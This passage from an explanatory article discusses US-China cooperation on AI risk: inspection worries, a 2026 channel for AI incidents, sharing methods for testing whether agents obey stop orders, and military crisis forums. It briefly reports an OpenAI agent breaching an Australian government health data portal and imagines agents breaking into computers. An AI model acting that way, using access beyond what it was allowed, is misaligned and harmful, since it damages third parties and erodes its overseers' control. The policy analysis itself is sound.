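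Sceptics also worry that the talks themselves would help the rival. To prove that a training run stayed within a limit, a developer might have to show inspectors its code, its methods and the layout of its data centre, which would help anyone trying to copy the model or sabotage the building. A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks may contain working attacks. Trump gave a simple version of this argument in September: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

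China also has reason to be wary of inspections, because an accurate count of its chips would show the United States how many it had smuggled and where export controls were failing.

These are strong objections to a cap on AI training or a ban on code-breaking machines, and inspections would have to improve a great deal to overcome them. The objections matter less for measures that a country would gain nothing by violating.

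### Measures that need little trust

The Moscow-Washington hotline, which opened in 1963, did not require either government to believe everything the other sent. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American spy ship, the USS Liberty. The United States used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft it had launched were going to help the ship. Soviet forces could check this by watching the aircraft.

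The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council used almost the same wording with "AI" in place of "SI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next exchange was due in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggests this meant the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent was still saying that month that the two countries were establishing the channel.

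The United States and China first have to decide what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. If the portal had been Chinese, officials in Beijing might have mistaken the breach for an American attack.

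Triolo adds that each government must first require its own companies to report such incidents, because it can't warn others about an incident it doesn't know about. A government could also falsely call a deliberate attack an accident. The warning would be more convincing if it included technical details the victim could check against its own records, such as the addresses the agent used and when it started. The sender would want to reveal as little as possible about the model, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on protecting that information.

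Rivals can also share testing methods. Bessent expects the two countries to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A nuclear precedent dates from 1962, when a Pentagon official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would build its own. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons had locks too, and knowing that the locks existed didn't help anyone open them.

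The same reasoning applies to a method for checking whether an AI agent obeys an order to stop. It applies less well to a test of how effectively an agent attacks networks, because a developer could use that test to train a better attacker. Officials could begin with methods for checking obedience and leave out tests of attack ability.

Advance notice is another easy measure. In September 2024 China told the United States and some other countries before it fired a long-range missile into the Pacific, its first such test there in over 40 years. A navy could likewise announce where it was about to test a swarm of autonomous boats, so that nobody mistook a malfunction for an attack, and it could do this without revealing the boats' software.

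The US and Chinese militaries already have forums for discussing how to hold back. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and they are preparing a memorandum on preventing crises. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* calls this the group's first meeting, but *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it the fourth. At the maritime talks in Shanghai later that month, the two sides reviewed rules for encounters between ships and aircraft. These rules could be extended to uncrewed ships and aircraft.

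The channel's main weakness is that Beijing sometimes cuts contact to show anger. It suspended military communication in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel might therefore not be working during a dispute, when an AI incident would be especially dangerous.

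Routine exchanges between technical staff may continue after ministers have stopped calling each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range missiles. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, it said it would keep sending those notices.
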